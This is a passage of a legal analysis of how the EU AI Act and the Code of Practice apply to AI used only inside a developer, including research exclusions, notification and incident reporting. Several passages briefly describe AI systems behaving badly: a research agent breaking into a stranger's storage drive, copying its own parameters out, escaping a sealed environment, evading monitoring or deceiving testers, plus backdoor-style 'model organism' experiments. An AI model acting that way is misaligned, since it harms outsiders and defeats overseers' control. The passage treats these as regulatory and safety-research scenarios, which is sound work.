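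The result in court is therefore hard to predict. Judges who gave most weight to the Act's purpose would have enough text to uphold the Commission, but those who wanted a clear basis in the articles before allowing a fine could decide the other way on a plausible reading of the text. The provisions at issue have more than one reasonable interpretation, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) quotes the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, as saying that this is true of many of the most consequential provisions on these models.

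A strict approach to recitals would also disadvantage developers, because the exception for internal processes appears only in recital 97. If a court found some other basis in the articles for covering internal models, a developer that had just persuaded it to disregard one sentence of the recital would have difficulty relying on the exception in the next.

### A wide reading of placing on the market

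Pistillo also considers whether internal use could amount to placing on the market under the articles, without relying on the recital. This involves reading "supply" as making available, giving "use" a broad meaning, and treating anything done in a business-related context as commercial activity, with or without payment. A company would then place a model on the market by making it available for use in its own business, as long as that use was on the Union market.

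In support, Pistillo cites the Commission's guidelines, whose examples of placing on the market include a model "used for internal processes". The quotation omits the condition that the processes must be essential to a product or service for third parties or affect people's rights in the EU.

The full wording partly supports the argument, because it shows the Commission accepts that a company can place a model on the market without handing it to an outsider. This departs from the Commission's general position on own use. But the wording does not support the idea that all business use counts. If all business use counted, the Commission would have had no reason to add a condition, since a process can take place in the course of business without being essential to customers. Pistillo also uses the example to support a wide reading for AI systems, although the Commission wrote it only for general-purpose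 models.

Even with its condition, the example is hard to reconcile with the Blue Guide, which requires at least two persons for making a product available. The European Commission asks readers to interpret all nine examples in line with that guide. The first half of the example may fit, because a customer whose chatbot request passes through a screening model receives a service that depends on the model, which is something like an indirect supply. The second half is more difficult, because a rejected job applicant has received nothing from the company. That half makes sense only as a restatement of recital 97.

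The wide reading has another problem. Article 3 defines making available as supply, so explaining "supply" as making available is circular. Pistillo also draws on the deforestation regulation, but if the legislators had wanted the same result in the AI Act, they could have copied that regulation's words about use in one's own business.

Pistillo acknowledges the main weakness of the wide reading. Putting into service would differ from placing on the market only by also covering uses outside business. Almost every internal system would meet both tests, and the legislators' decision to use two terms for systems and one for models would have almost no effect. Much of recital 97 would also be unnecessary, because a model would be on the market as soon as staff began to use it for work, whether or not it was part of a system. The wide reading is the argument for coverage that is least likely to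 succeed.

### Weaker models inside the Act and stronger ones outside

Pistillo's remaining argument is about the consequences of covering internal AI systems but excluding internal general-purpose models and the systems containing them. The Act would then apply to a company's internal tool for predicting protein structures, which uses a narrow model, but not to an internal agent built on the most capable model the company had ever trained. Developers' best models are often unreleased. Pistillo cites a report by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that in early 2026 companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

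Excluding unreleased models would fit poorly with the legislators' stated reasons for regulating general-purpose models. Recital 110 includes risks from models that train other models, which can happen entirely inside one company. The European Commission cites the same recital for the risk of losing control over autonomous models, and that risk does not depend on release either.

The anomaly is smaller than it first appears, however. Article 2 does not exclude a system from the Act for containing a general-purpose model, and recital 97 provides that the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems. If a court held that the model in the research agent was not on the market, the agent would still be an AI system that the company had put into service. The Act would therefore cover weak and strong systems alike, and only the additional duties for the model would not apply.

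That extra layer matters most for advanced AI, because the duties for systems depend on use, and writing code and planning experiments are not obviously regulated uses. This leaves a narrower anomaly. The company would have to assess the systemic risks of a model it sold to customers, but not those of a stronger model that its own engineers used with fewer safeguards.

A developer could reply that the legislators chose this result. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk partly by reference to effects on the Union market and to harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which suggests a concern with models that other companies build on. Pistillo also acknowledges a view in the legal literature that the duties for models are a light version of those for systems, which would make it less surprising if they started later. A court may use an odd result to choose between two readings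 of a text, but it cannot add a trigger that the text does not contain. The argument is therefore useful mainly as support for the argument based on integration. If "supply" is ambiguous, the anomaly is a good reason to resolve the ambiguity in favour of coverage.

### Internal versions of a model already on sale

An internal model may fall within the Act without any of these arguments, because it may already be on the market in another form. In its guidelines, the European Commission takes a broad view of what counts as one model. A model's life begins with the large pre-training run, in which it acquires its general abilities from a huge body of data. Any further development by the same developer, before or after release, is part of the same model.

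Suppose a company sells a model and then spends another 5 × 10^24 operations training a version for its own researchers, which it never releases. Under the AI Office's draft guidelines of April 2025, the internal version would have been presumed a distinct model for the purposes of systemic risk, because the company used more than about 3 × 10^24 operations to modify its own model. The final guidelines have no such threshold for a developer's own modifications. Under them, the internal version is a later stage of a model that the company has already placed on the market, and the Commission expects a provider to keep assessing systemic risk throughout a model's development, market availability and use.

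Developers often make a cheaper model by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The European Commission says it takes a broad view of what counts as one model because techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If a company sold a small model distilled from a large internal one, the Commission could argue that the two were the same model and that the sale had placed the large one on the market too. The company would have a better defence if the small model had gone through its own large pre-training run.

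This approach avoids the problem of own use, since somebody outside the company has received a version of the model. But the Act itself does not specify when two versions count as the same model. Recital 97 recognises that a company can modify or fine-tune models "into new models", and does not exclude the original developer. A court could therefore find that a version with much greater abilities was a new model, and the company would again have to argue about internal use.

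### The stronger model in the research agent

The example developer trained its stronger model separately from the older one it sells, so the older model's release does not bring the stronger one under the Act. Whether the Act applies to the stronger model depends on how the company uses it. The table applies the Commission's reading to several possible uses and compares an ordinary general-purpose model with one that has systemic risk. It covers only models that are past the research and prototyping stage.

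| Use of the unreleased model | Ordinary general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| In the research agent, with users in Dublin | Only if the work is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights | Yes |
| In a tool that screens EU customers' requests to a paid chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| In the research agent, with users only in California, who send reports to Dublin | Probably not | Probably not |

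When the Dublin engineers receive their accounts, the company probably puts the agent into service, as the previous section explained. On the Commission's reading, it also places the stronger model on the market at that moment. Because the law presumes that the model has systemic risk, the company cannot use the exception for internal processes unless it rebuts that presumption. The company should expect the Commission to treat it as the model's provider. To contest that, it would have to ask a court to hold that recital 97 is not a sufficient basis for treating it as one.

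If the model were less capable, the company would have to show that the agent's work was not essential to what it sold. It could point out that it served customers before the agent existed, but that would become less convincing as the agent took over more of the coding, until the staff could no longer maintain the product without it. The Act does not define "essential", and the agent's work might gradually become essential without the company noticing.

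The third row shows a difference between the model and the system around it. If engineers in California send the agent's recommendations to Dublin, the agent probably falls under Article 2(1)(c), because people in the EU use its output. That provision does not cover the model, because it is limited to AI systems. The sentence on integration in recital 97 does not apply either, because the company has not put the agent into service in the EU. The company could therefore keep the stronger model outside the Act by closing the Dublin accounts, and its Dublin office could still benefit from the agent's work.

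An authority might cite the ninth example in the guidelines against this arrangement. The example requires the people whose rights are affected to be in the EU, but does not mention where the company's staff are. If the agent broke into the retired teacher's storage drive in Lyon, the company's internal process would literally have affected the rights of someone in the Union. The company could answer that the example covers what a process normally does, such as sorting applicants, and not accidents. It could add that Articles 3(9) and 3(10), which the Commission wants the example to agree with, require supply on the Union market. Both are good answers, and the authority could make its argument only after the harm had happened.

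The company would be in a weaker position if the Dublin office were a subsidiary that built its own agent on the stronger model, because the parent would then be supplying the model to another legal person. According to the European Commission, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes it available to another company in the EU. Handing the model over in California would not avoid this, because the Commission would treat the model as placed on the EU market once the subsidiary put its agent into service in Dublin. The Commission's aim is to ensure that all general-purpose models used in the EU comply with the Act. The parent could avoid being the provider by clearly and unequivocally excluding use in the EU, but if the subsidiary still put its agent into service there, the subsidiary would become the provider.

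## Which research and testing falls outside the AI Act?

The AI Act excludes AI that its developer builds and uses only for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development on any other AI system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. The example developer's research agent probably qualifies for neither exclusion, because staff already rely on it and its work goes into the company's products. The company has a better argument for excluding the model inside the agent, based on the definition of a general-purpose model.

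### Research with AI and research on AI

Article 2(6) concerns AI used to do research. In the text that the Council of the EU adopted in 2024, it excludes AI systems and models, "including their output", if a developer specifically builds them and puts them into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo gives the example of a model that Google DeepMind built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. Biologists could use such a model daily for years without coming under the Act.

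Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", whether the aim is scientific or commercial. A firm building a system to sort job applications can train, test and rebuild it under this exclusion until it supplies the system to an employer. Other EU law, such as data protection law, applies throughout.

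Pistillo sees Article 2(8) as consistent with the Act's ordinary scope, not as an exception to it, because the Act applies to providers only once they place something on the market or put it into service. Article 2(6) is a true exception because it can exclude a system that is already in service. It is therefore more useful than Article 2(8) to a company that uses AI internally.

Article 2(6) also gives some support to the view that the Act covers own use. Scientists often build tools for their own laboratory, and the legislators would have had less reason to exclude those tools if own use never brought a system under the Act. The comparison on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the July 2026 amendments left both paragraphs unchanged.

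### AI built only for science

A system is exempt under Article 2(6) only if its developer intended it for scientific research both when building it and when putting it into service. Pistillo reads "specifically" in the provision as referring to a custom-built tool, and "sole" as ruling out a tool with a second purpose. A general chatbot used by a drug company's chemists is not exempt, even if they use it only for basic research.

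Recital 25 supports this narrow reading, providing that any other AI system that may be used for research "should remain subject to the provisions of this Regulation". Kwon and Casper also consider the exception narrow. On the same point, Pistillo refers to Michèle Finck's *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (GRUR International, 2025). In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, Wernick and Meding (2025) warn AI researchers that the Act's duties can apply to them, and describe the required paperwork as a potential obstacle to science.

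Recital 109 would also exempt people who merely use a model for scientific research, though it encourages them to comply voluntarily. Pistillo's objection that a recital cannot override an article applies here too. The recital is also a poor fit for a large AI company, because it is about keeping duties proportionate to the type of provider and goes on to call for simpler compliance for small businesses.

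Article 2(6) is harder to apply when a company builds a system only for science around a model that it trained for general use. The provision excludes "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo suggests that the word "or" could allow one of them to fall outside the Act without the other. The commentary on Article 2 in the same collection takes a different view. If Pistillo is right, the company would have no duties for the system but might still have duties for the model under the Commission's reading of recital 97, because the wording of Article 2(6) implies that even a purely scientific system has been put into service.

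Both exclusions mention putting models into service, although Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" only for systems. This wording fits the Commission's view that a model can be put into service as part of a system. But it may equally be careless drafting, so a court is unlikely to give it much weight.

### Scientific and product-oriented research

Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented research, testing and development". The Act applies to neither before a system is released, but once a system is in service, only scientific research has its own exclusion. Pistillo concludes that the Act covers an AI system intended for product-oriented research as soon as it goes into service.

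One step in this argument is open to question, because the recital uses "product-oriented" to describe research on AI systems, whereas Pistillo applies it to research that AI systems carry out. But the word "scientific" in Article 2(6) must exclude some kinds of research, and product development is the obvious candidate. Pistillo also mentions a possible narrower reading, in which "scientific research and development" means science in general and does not include research on AI.

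The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo proposes borrowing definitions from REACH, the chemicals regulation under which some duties start at manufacture. REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or chemical research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product and process orientated research covers scientific work connected with developing a product or further developing a substance.

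According to European Chemicals Agency guidance that Pistillo cites, scientific research may include experiments and routine quality control "at a laboratory scale". Conditions count as controlled if the laboratory minimises or controls the exposure of people and the environment to the substance, for example by letting only qualified people handle it and collecting the waste. Product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant or improving it in full production.

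Pistillo takes two tests from these definitions, the scale of the research and its purpose, and applies them to AI. Research on "model organisms" falls on the scientific side. These are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular fault so that they can study it safely. In one experiment, researchers trained models with a hidden harmful behaviour and then checked whether safety training removed it. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its answers, also falls on the scientific side. For example, OpenAI trained models similar in design to the outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their internal connections to zero, which made their calculations easier to separate and follow.

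Pistillo classes work as product-oriented if it improves AI capabilities, AI products or the process of training them. Examples include a training method that repairs weaknesses in a company's current systems and a way to get more work out of the processors that run models.

### Large projects, private research and later products

Pistillo acknowledges an obvious difficulty with the scale test, which is that some pure science is enormous. About 3,000 authors signed the paper in which one of the teams at CERN's Large Hadron Collider announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. The Human Brain Project was also very large. Advanced AI may be most useful to science in projects of this size.

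The scale test also has little basis in the AI Act. Tonnage matters throughout REACH, but Article 2(6) mentions no quantity. A court could use the amount of training computation instead of tonnage, but this would penalise some of the most useful safety research. Researchers testing whether the most capable models deceive their testers may have to study those models, because small ones may not behave in the same way.

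The requirement of controlled conditions is easier to apply to AI. Pistillo suggests that the law may regulate scientific research less because an accident under controlled conditions does less damage. That reasoning covers an AI system in a sealed test environment, but not an agent that can edit live code and start training runs.

A company could also rely on data protection law. Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research, and it does not mention scale. Pistillo cites Finck as drawing parallels between the GDPR and the AI Act. If the AI Act used the same concept, a commercial AI laboratory could describe much of its work as scientific.

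The comparison with data protection law helps the company less than it seems to. That law relaxes some rules for scientific research, but most of it still applies. Article 2(6) excludes a system from the AI Act completely, which is a good reason to read the exclusion more narrowly. The AI Act's preamble also distinguishes product-oriented research from scientific research, while recital 159 of the GDPR counts technological development as scientific research without making that distinction.

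The purpose test is hard to apply when research findings later feed into products. Pistillo gives the example of an AI system that invents and tests a new way for models to learn, which a developer then adapts for its next generation of models. Safety research raises the same problem. A study of hidden harmful behaviour may begin as pure science, but a year later the company may be using its results to train every model it sells.

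Article 2(6) partly answers the question, because the exclusion depends on the purpose for which someone developed the system and put it into service. If that purpose was only scientific at the time, a later, unexpected commercial use of the findings should not cancel the exclusion. If the company planned from the start to use the results in its next model, science was not the sole purpose. An authority would have to establish the purpose from project plans and budgets, and a company that knew the rule could write those documents to show a purely scientific one.

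The Commission has received requests to clarify both exclusions. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) mentions in particular requests about pre-clinical research and medical product development, and the European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* says the Commission will prioritise the subject. The Commission does not appear to have published this guidance yet. Guidance written mainly for medicine may also leave open how the exclusions apply to AI that helps build other AI.

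### Testing in the real world

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Article 3(57) defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Such a test does not count as placing on the market or putting into service if it meets the conditions in Article 57 or Article 60. Article 57 covers testing in regulatory sandboxes, which an authority supervises, and Article 60 covers testing of high-risk systems outside them.

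A company that tests an agent on a copy of its code, in a network with no outside connection, is working in a simulated environment. If it runs the agent on its live code and the open internet, it will struggle to argue that this is a laboratory test. It may not be able to use Article 60 either, because an agent that writes code and plans experiments is not obviously a high-risk system. Neither the exclusion nor the special rules for real-world tests would then apply, and an authority could argue that the company had put the agent into service.

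Accidents are harder to classify. If an agent breaks out of a sealed environment, its developer has not chosen to test it in the real world, but the agent is no longer in a laboratory. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that whether the Act covers such agents has already come up in the EU's investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Article 2(8) does not let a provider ignore the Act until release. Under Recital 114, providers of models with systemic risk should evaluate them before first placing them on the market. The two provisions are compatible if this duty applies only when the model is eventually released. On that reading, a developer does not breach the Act by testing a model badly if it then abandons the model, but a developer that releases the model must be able to show that it did the evaluations beforehand.

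### The definition of a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) defines general-purpose AI models but excludes those that a company uses for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing them on the market. This may be the most useful provision for the example developer because, read literally, it excludes the stronger model while the company uses it for research and does not release it, which could be for as long as the model exists.

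The Commission could answer that the company placed the model on the market, within the meaning of recital 97, when it put the agent into service in Dublin, and that the period "before" market placement ended then. The company could reply that recital 97 applies only to general-purpose models, and that its model is not one while the exception lasts. Both arguments would be circular, because the Commission's assumes that the model is a general-purpose model and the company's assumes that the exception still applies.

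The exception could be read as covering research on the model, as Article 2(8) does, but not research that the model performs. The words "prototyping" and "before" suggest a model that is being developed into a product. This reading also avoids the strange result that a company could keep its most capable model outside the rules by using it to build an even more capable one, a risk that recital 110 mentions.

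Recital 112 also counts against a broad exception. It says a provider should notify the AI Office within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will meet it, and that providers can know this before training is complete. Such early notification would make little sense if no model could be a general-purpose model before its release.

Still, the company's argument rests on the wording of an article, while much of the answer to it comes from recitals. A court that had doubts about relying on recital 97 could use Article 3(63) as a second reason for leaving the model out. The argument would be weaker for the agent's everyday work on the desktop app. "Development" could in theory include any software development, but next to "research" and "prototyping" it more naturally means developing the model.

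### A model that works while it is still in training

Engineers usually start with small experiments, then pre-train the model and improve it through further training. Pistillo considers it unclear whether Article 2(8) covers all or only some of these stages. The difficult cases come in the last stage, when a model may already be good enough to do useful work.

Developers use models at this point, as Anthropic's staff did with snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6. If a snapshot writes code that the company keeps, the session can be both a test and ordinary work.

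The exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when someone puts the system into service, which a company can do before the system is finished. The article does not mention the end of training. That date would be convenient as a dividing line, but the company controls it and could postpone it indefinitely. The Commission likewise does not let manufacturers use a machine for production during its testing period.

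What the company does with the results is therefore better evidence of whether it is testing or using the model than the state of the model is. If it gives a snapshot to twenty engineers for a week, asks them to compare the code it writes with the older model's, and throws the code away, it is testing the snapshot. If the engineers add the code to the company's products and ask to keep the snapshot after the week ends, the company is using it. An authority could look at how many people had access, how much of the output the company kept and whether withdrawing the snapshot would have stopped work.

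Some cases would still mix development with real use. The company might train the model further on records of how engineers corrected its work, so that every real task also served as training. Article 2(8) would be a weak defence, because it protects development only before a system is put into service, and the company would still have supplied the system to its staff even if their work helped train it.

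Frequent updates do not exempt much more of the company's development work. If each new version were a separate system, its development would be exempt only until staff received it. If all the versions were one system, that system would already be in service, and later development would not be covered by the exemption for work done before that point.

### Four activities of the example developer

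The table applies the two exclusions to four kinds of work, assuming that staff in Dublin take part in each.

| Activity | Article 2(6), only for science | Article 2(8), before market or service |
|---|---|---|
| Safety experiment on a small model | Probably | Yes |
| Pre-release test in a sealed environment | No | Yes |
| Daily coding by staff with the agent | No | No |
| Automated design of the next model | Probably not | Yes for the next model, no for the agent |

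In the safety experiment, the company trains a small model to hide a harmful behaviour and checks whether its usual safety training removes that behaviour. Nobody uses the model for anything else, and the company deletes it afterwards. The experiment is close to Pistillo's examples of scientific research. Even if a court found the purpose partly commercial, the company could still rely on Article 2(8), because it never put the model into service.

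The answer could change if the safety team used a version of the stronger model instead. Kwon and Casper report that AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for internal research and development. The company might have made such a version purely for science, but it did not train the underlying model for that purpose. The company could also rely less on Article 2(8), since it already uses the same model in the agent.

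In the pre-release test, the company puts a new version of the agent in a sealed copy of its network and spends two weeks trying to make it misbehave. The company is deciding whether to give the new version to staff and later to customers, so the test is product-oriented and Article 2(6) does not apply. Article 2(8) excludes the test from the Act until the company moves it to live systems or lets staff start relying on the new version.

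Daily coding is the simplest case. The agent fixes faults in the desktop app and adds features customers have asked for. This work is neither scientific research nor a test of the agent, even if the tool is called a research agent.

When a company automates the design of its next model, Article 2(8) excludes work on that model from the Act because it is still in development. The agent that plans the experiments and starts the training runs is already in service. The company could argue that Article 2(8) excludes "any" development activity, including the tools used in it, but recital 25 keeps other AI systems used for research within the Act.

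Article 2(6) probably does not exempt the agent either, because the agent also writes product code and helps develop the next model, which is a future product. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude", which is product development under almost any definition.

The company could strengthen its case for falling outside the Act by building a separate agent only for interpretability research. It would then have to stop engineers from using that agent for other work. Recital 24 provides that military AI comes under the Act if someone uses it for civilian purposes, even temporarily, and a court might well take the same view of a scientific agent that engineers sometimes used to fix the company's app.

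## What duties would apply to AI used only internally?

If the AI Act covers a system that a company uses only internally, the company's duties depend mainly on what it uses the system for. The company would have heavy duties for an in-house tool that screens job applicants, but almost none for an in-house agent that designs new AI models. It would have more duties for the model inside the agent if that model has systemic risk and the Commission is right that the Act covers it. The company would then have to assess and reduce the model's risks during development and use, but the most detailed reporting starts only when a model reaches the market.

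### A hiring tool and a research agent

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, and the others because they are intended for uses listed in Annex III. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the areas Annex III covers.

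Suppose the example developer builds a second internal tool to read applications for jobs in Dublin and rank the candidates. Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed areas if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. However, it never exempts a system that profiles people, as a tool that ranks candidates almost certainly does.

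Before the personnel department uses the tool, the company must therefore set up a risk management process, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. It must then assess the tool's conformity, which it can do itself for a hiring tool, sign a declaration, add the CE marking and register the tool in a public EU database. As the deployer, it must also assign trained staff to oversee the tool, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using AI. These duties apply even though the company never intended to sell the tool.

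Annex III does not mention writing software, designing experiments or training AI models. The research agent would stay off the list even if it became far more capable, because the list is based on how systems are used. Three lighter sets of rules remain. Under Article 4, as amended in July 2026, the company must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work in most circumstances. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way, with no express exception for reports that stay inside the company.

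The amendments gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems that they had placed on the market before 2 August. On a literal reading, this extra time did not cover a system that a company had only put into service for its own use. The legislators probably did not have internal tools in mind when they wrote this rule.

The agent could become high-risk if the company gave it new work. Annex III also covers systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. If the agent began assigning repairs to engineers based on how quickly they had finished earlier ones, the company would probably have the same duties as for the hiring tool. The Commission's draft guidance on excluding high-risk uses also covers agentic platforms, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. An internal agent has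 no marketing or customer contracts, so the company would have to state the exclusion in its technical documentation and its rules for staff.

Work on data centres is a closer case, because Annex III covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure. But under the amended Article 6, a system used solely to optimise performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that schedules computing jobs more efficiently would therefore normally fall outside the list, while one that controls fire protection would be much more likely to fall within it.

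### The new dates for high-risk systems

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to, which now apply from 2 August 2028. The company can therefore use the hiring tool for another year before the Annex III duties begin.

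Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a private company's system already in service on the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts using its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep using the same design indefinitely without complying with those rules. If it replaced the model behind the tool a year later, it would probably have to comply in full. The bans in Article 5 apply in any case.

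### Notification during training

The rules for models with systemic risk already apply, and the July amendments left Articles 52 and 55 unchanged. The two-week deadline mentioned in recital 112 is binding under Article 52, and it starts once a provider knows that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. If the company planned a training run of 10^26 operations, the model would cross the threshold a tenth of the way through. The company would know this before training started, so the two weeks could begin before there was a model to test.

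Article 52 places the duty to notify on the provider, but a company becomes a model's provider only by placing the model on the market. For a model meant for release, it makes sense to read "provider" as including a future provider, because early notification would otherwise be nearly impossible. The same reasoning covers a model intended for the Dublin staff's research agent, if the Commission is right that putting the agent into service places the model on the market. A company that intended to use the model only in California could argue that it would never be a provider.

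The European Commission's questions and answers give some support to both sides. In one passage, the Commission says that providers must notify it of models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market". In another, it says that if it rejects a provider's argument that a model above the threshold does not have systemic risk, the provider's duties apply "from the moment the model meets the compute threshold". That moment may come months before any release.

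A notification need only show that the model meets the threshold and include any arguments the provider wants to make against the classification. The company would not have to say that it planned to build a research agent. But the Commission would learn that the model existed or would soon exist, and it could then ask questions.

### Risks from development and use

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The risks they must assess include those from developing and using the model, as well as from placing it on the market. An accident during training or a dangerous internal project could therefore be relevant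 to that assessment even if no customer received the model.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* of July 2025 has a Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) that sets out how signatories can show that they comply with Article 55. Companies that do not sign must show it in some other way. The chapter covers models, not systems, but signatories should take account of the system around a model where it affects the risk. The glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory or by others, so a developer's own use counts.

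Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously "along the entire model lifecycle". Signatories choose trigger points for lighter tests, using criteria such as training computation, the stage of development, who has access or what the model can do with its tools. These tests may be automated and need not meet the Code's full standards for evaluations. The example developer could set one trigger when the first staff receive the agent and another when the agent is allowed to start training runs without approval. The developer must carry out a full assessment at least before it places the model on the market.

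Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. This is the Code's most important rule for internal AI, because it can require a company to stop using a model that nobody outside the company has received. For example, if a company found that its agent could evade monitoring, it would have to reduce that risk before its engineers continued to use the agent.

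The company has considerable influence over the result because it writes the criteria for what is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, those criteria must normally include measurable capability levels, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, and the company must leave a safety margin. Kwon and Casper warn that a developer could still treat its internal environment as a low-risk setting that needs fewer safeguards. That argument would have some merit, because employees are easier to identify and supervise than customers, but it would be much weaker for an agent that runs unsupervised with access to the company's code.

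The security duty lasts until the company publishes the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) or securely deletes them, whether or not it ever sells the model. Models less capable than one that anyone can download are exempt. Samwald and colleagues define insider threats to include AI models, so the company must protect a model that isn't exempt against dishonest staff and prevent the model from copying itself out of the company's systems.

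### AI that develops other AI

Designing new AI models does not make the research agent high-risk, but Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a potential source of systemic risk, alongside the abilities to self-improve and to evade human oversight. Other listed sources include access to tools and computing power, and the degree of human oversight. The company must therefore also cover the agent's permissions to edit code and start training runs when it examines these risks.

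Every signatory must also consider four specified risks, one of which is that humans lose the ability to direct, change or shut down a model. Appendix 1.4 names "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as one way this could happen. So the company could not leave the agent's main job out of its assessment by calling it ordinary engineering.

Some developers already measure this ability. Pistillo quotes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A company could use such a threshold as one of its levels under Measure 4.1. It would also have to decide in advance what protections a model needed once it reached that level.

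Signatories must also tell the AI Office about this work in a Model Report, a detailed document about a model and its risks. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under Measure 7.3, it also outlines how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with other AI systems.

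These measures could reveal an internal research agent even if the agent's own model never needed a report. When the company releases its next model, the report must describe how the company developed that model and what it will use to improve it, so an honest report would have to mention the agent. But the AI Office might receive the report only after the agent had finished most of its work, and a general description need not include the agent's permissions or test results.

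### Models that will be released and models that will not

Under the Code, the company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The company may take up to 15 more business days if it submits a shorter interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. If the company plans to release a model to customers next year, it must assess the model's risks during development and describe the results by release. If it cancels the release and never uses the model, it does not have to submit a report.

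If the company never intends to release a model, its duties depend on what counts as placing the model on the market. On the Commission's reading of recital 97, this happens when the Dublin staff receive the agent, so the company would need a full assessment and a Model Report by then. If only the California staff used the agent, the report would probably never be due.

The table applies these rules to three models with systemic risk, assuming that the company has signed the Code and that no research exclusion applies. For the second model, it follows the Commission's reading.

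| Duty | For release next year, not yet in use | Only in an internal agent, with users in Dublin | Only in an internal agent, with users in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | During training | During training | Probably not |
| Assess risks throughout development | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Submit a Model Report | By release | By first use in Dublin | No |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

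Some duties are a poor fit for a model without customers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must give information to companies that build systems on it, but a model used only internally has no such companies. Signatories must give independent evaluators access to the most capable version available on the market, and they must monitor the model until they retire it from the market. A signatory whose model is among its most capable on the market must also normally update its Model Report every six months. The company could argue that these measures assume a real market and that the Commission's reading should not extend to purely internal use.

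Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. If this duty applied to the research agent's model, the company would have to reveal a model it had kept secret. The summary would give researchers and journalists one of the few outside signs that the model existed.

The duty to report incidents is easier to apply. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement. If the agent copied its own parameters to an outside server, the company would have five days. The same limit would apply to the break-in to the teacher's storage drive in Lyon if the breach counted as serious.

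### What the AI Office would not see

Kwon and Casper examined these rules in January 2026 and found three weaknesses. Because the Code ties Model Reports to market placement, they conclude that, for models that stay internal, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework, which describes its processes but not what a particular model can do. Regulators would see the framework and eventually learn of any serious accident, but would have little information about what happened in between.

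Kwon and Casper's conclusion is hard to reconcile with their view that recital 97 brings most internal models in operational use within the Act, since the company would then owe a Model Report. Samwald and colleagues do list "making available on the market" and "use" separately, which suggests they saw internal use as different from making a model available. But they also give the Act's definitions priority over the Code's terms. Kwon and Casper's conclusion is therefore most likely to be right for models still in training, models used only outside the EU, and, if a court rejects the Commission's reading, all internal models.

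Their second concern is that providers judge for themselves which changes are important. Measure 7.6 requires a new report if the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its earlier justification. If the agent gained access to the provider's email in January, a larger computing budget in February and permission to start other agents in March, the provider could call each change minor, although together they would make the agent much more powerful.

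The word "reasonable" gives the AI Office some room to disagree, and Measure 7.6 lists additional tools and more computing power as examples of relevant changes. A company could not defend its decision merely by showing that it sincerely thought the changes were minor. But to challenge the decision, the AI Office would need a record of the changes, which the company itself keeps.

The third weakness is the most serious. Regulators can demand information only if they know what to ask for and whom to ask, and they have no reason to start looking into an internal system. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which authorities need information to establish that a law applies, but cannot compel a company to provide that information until they have shown that the law applies.

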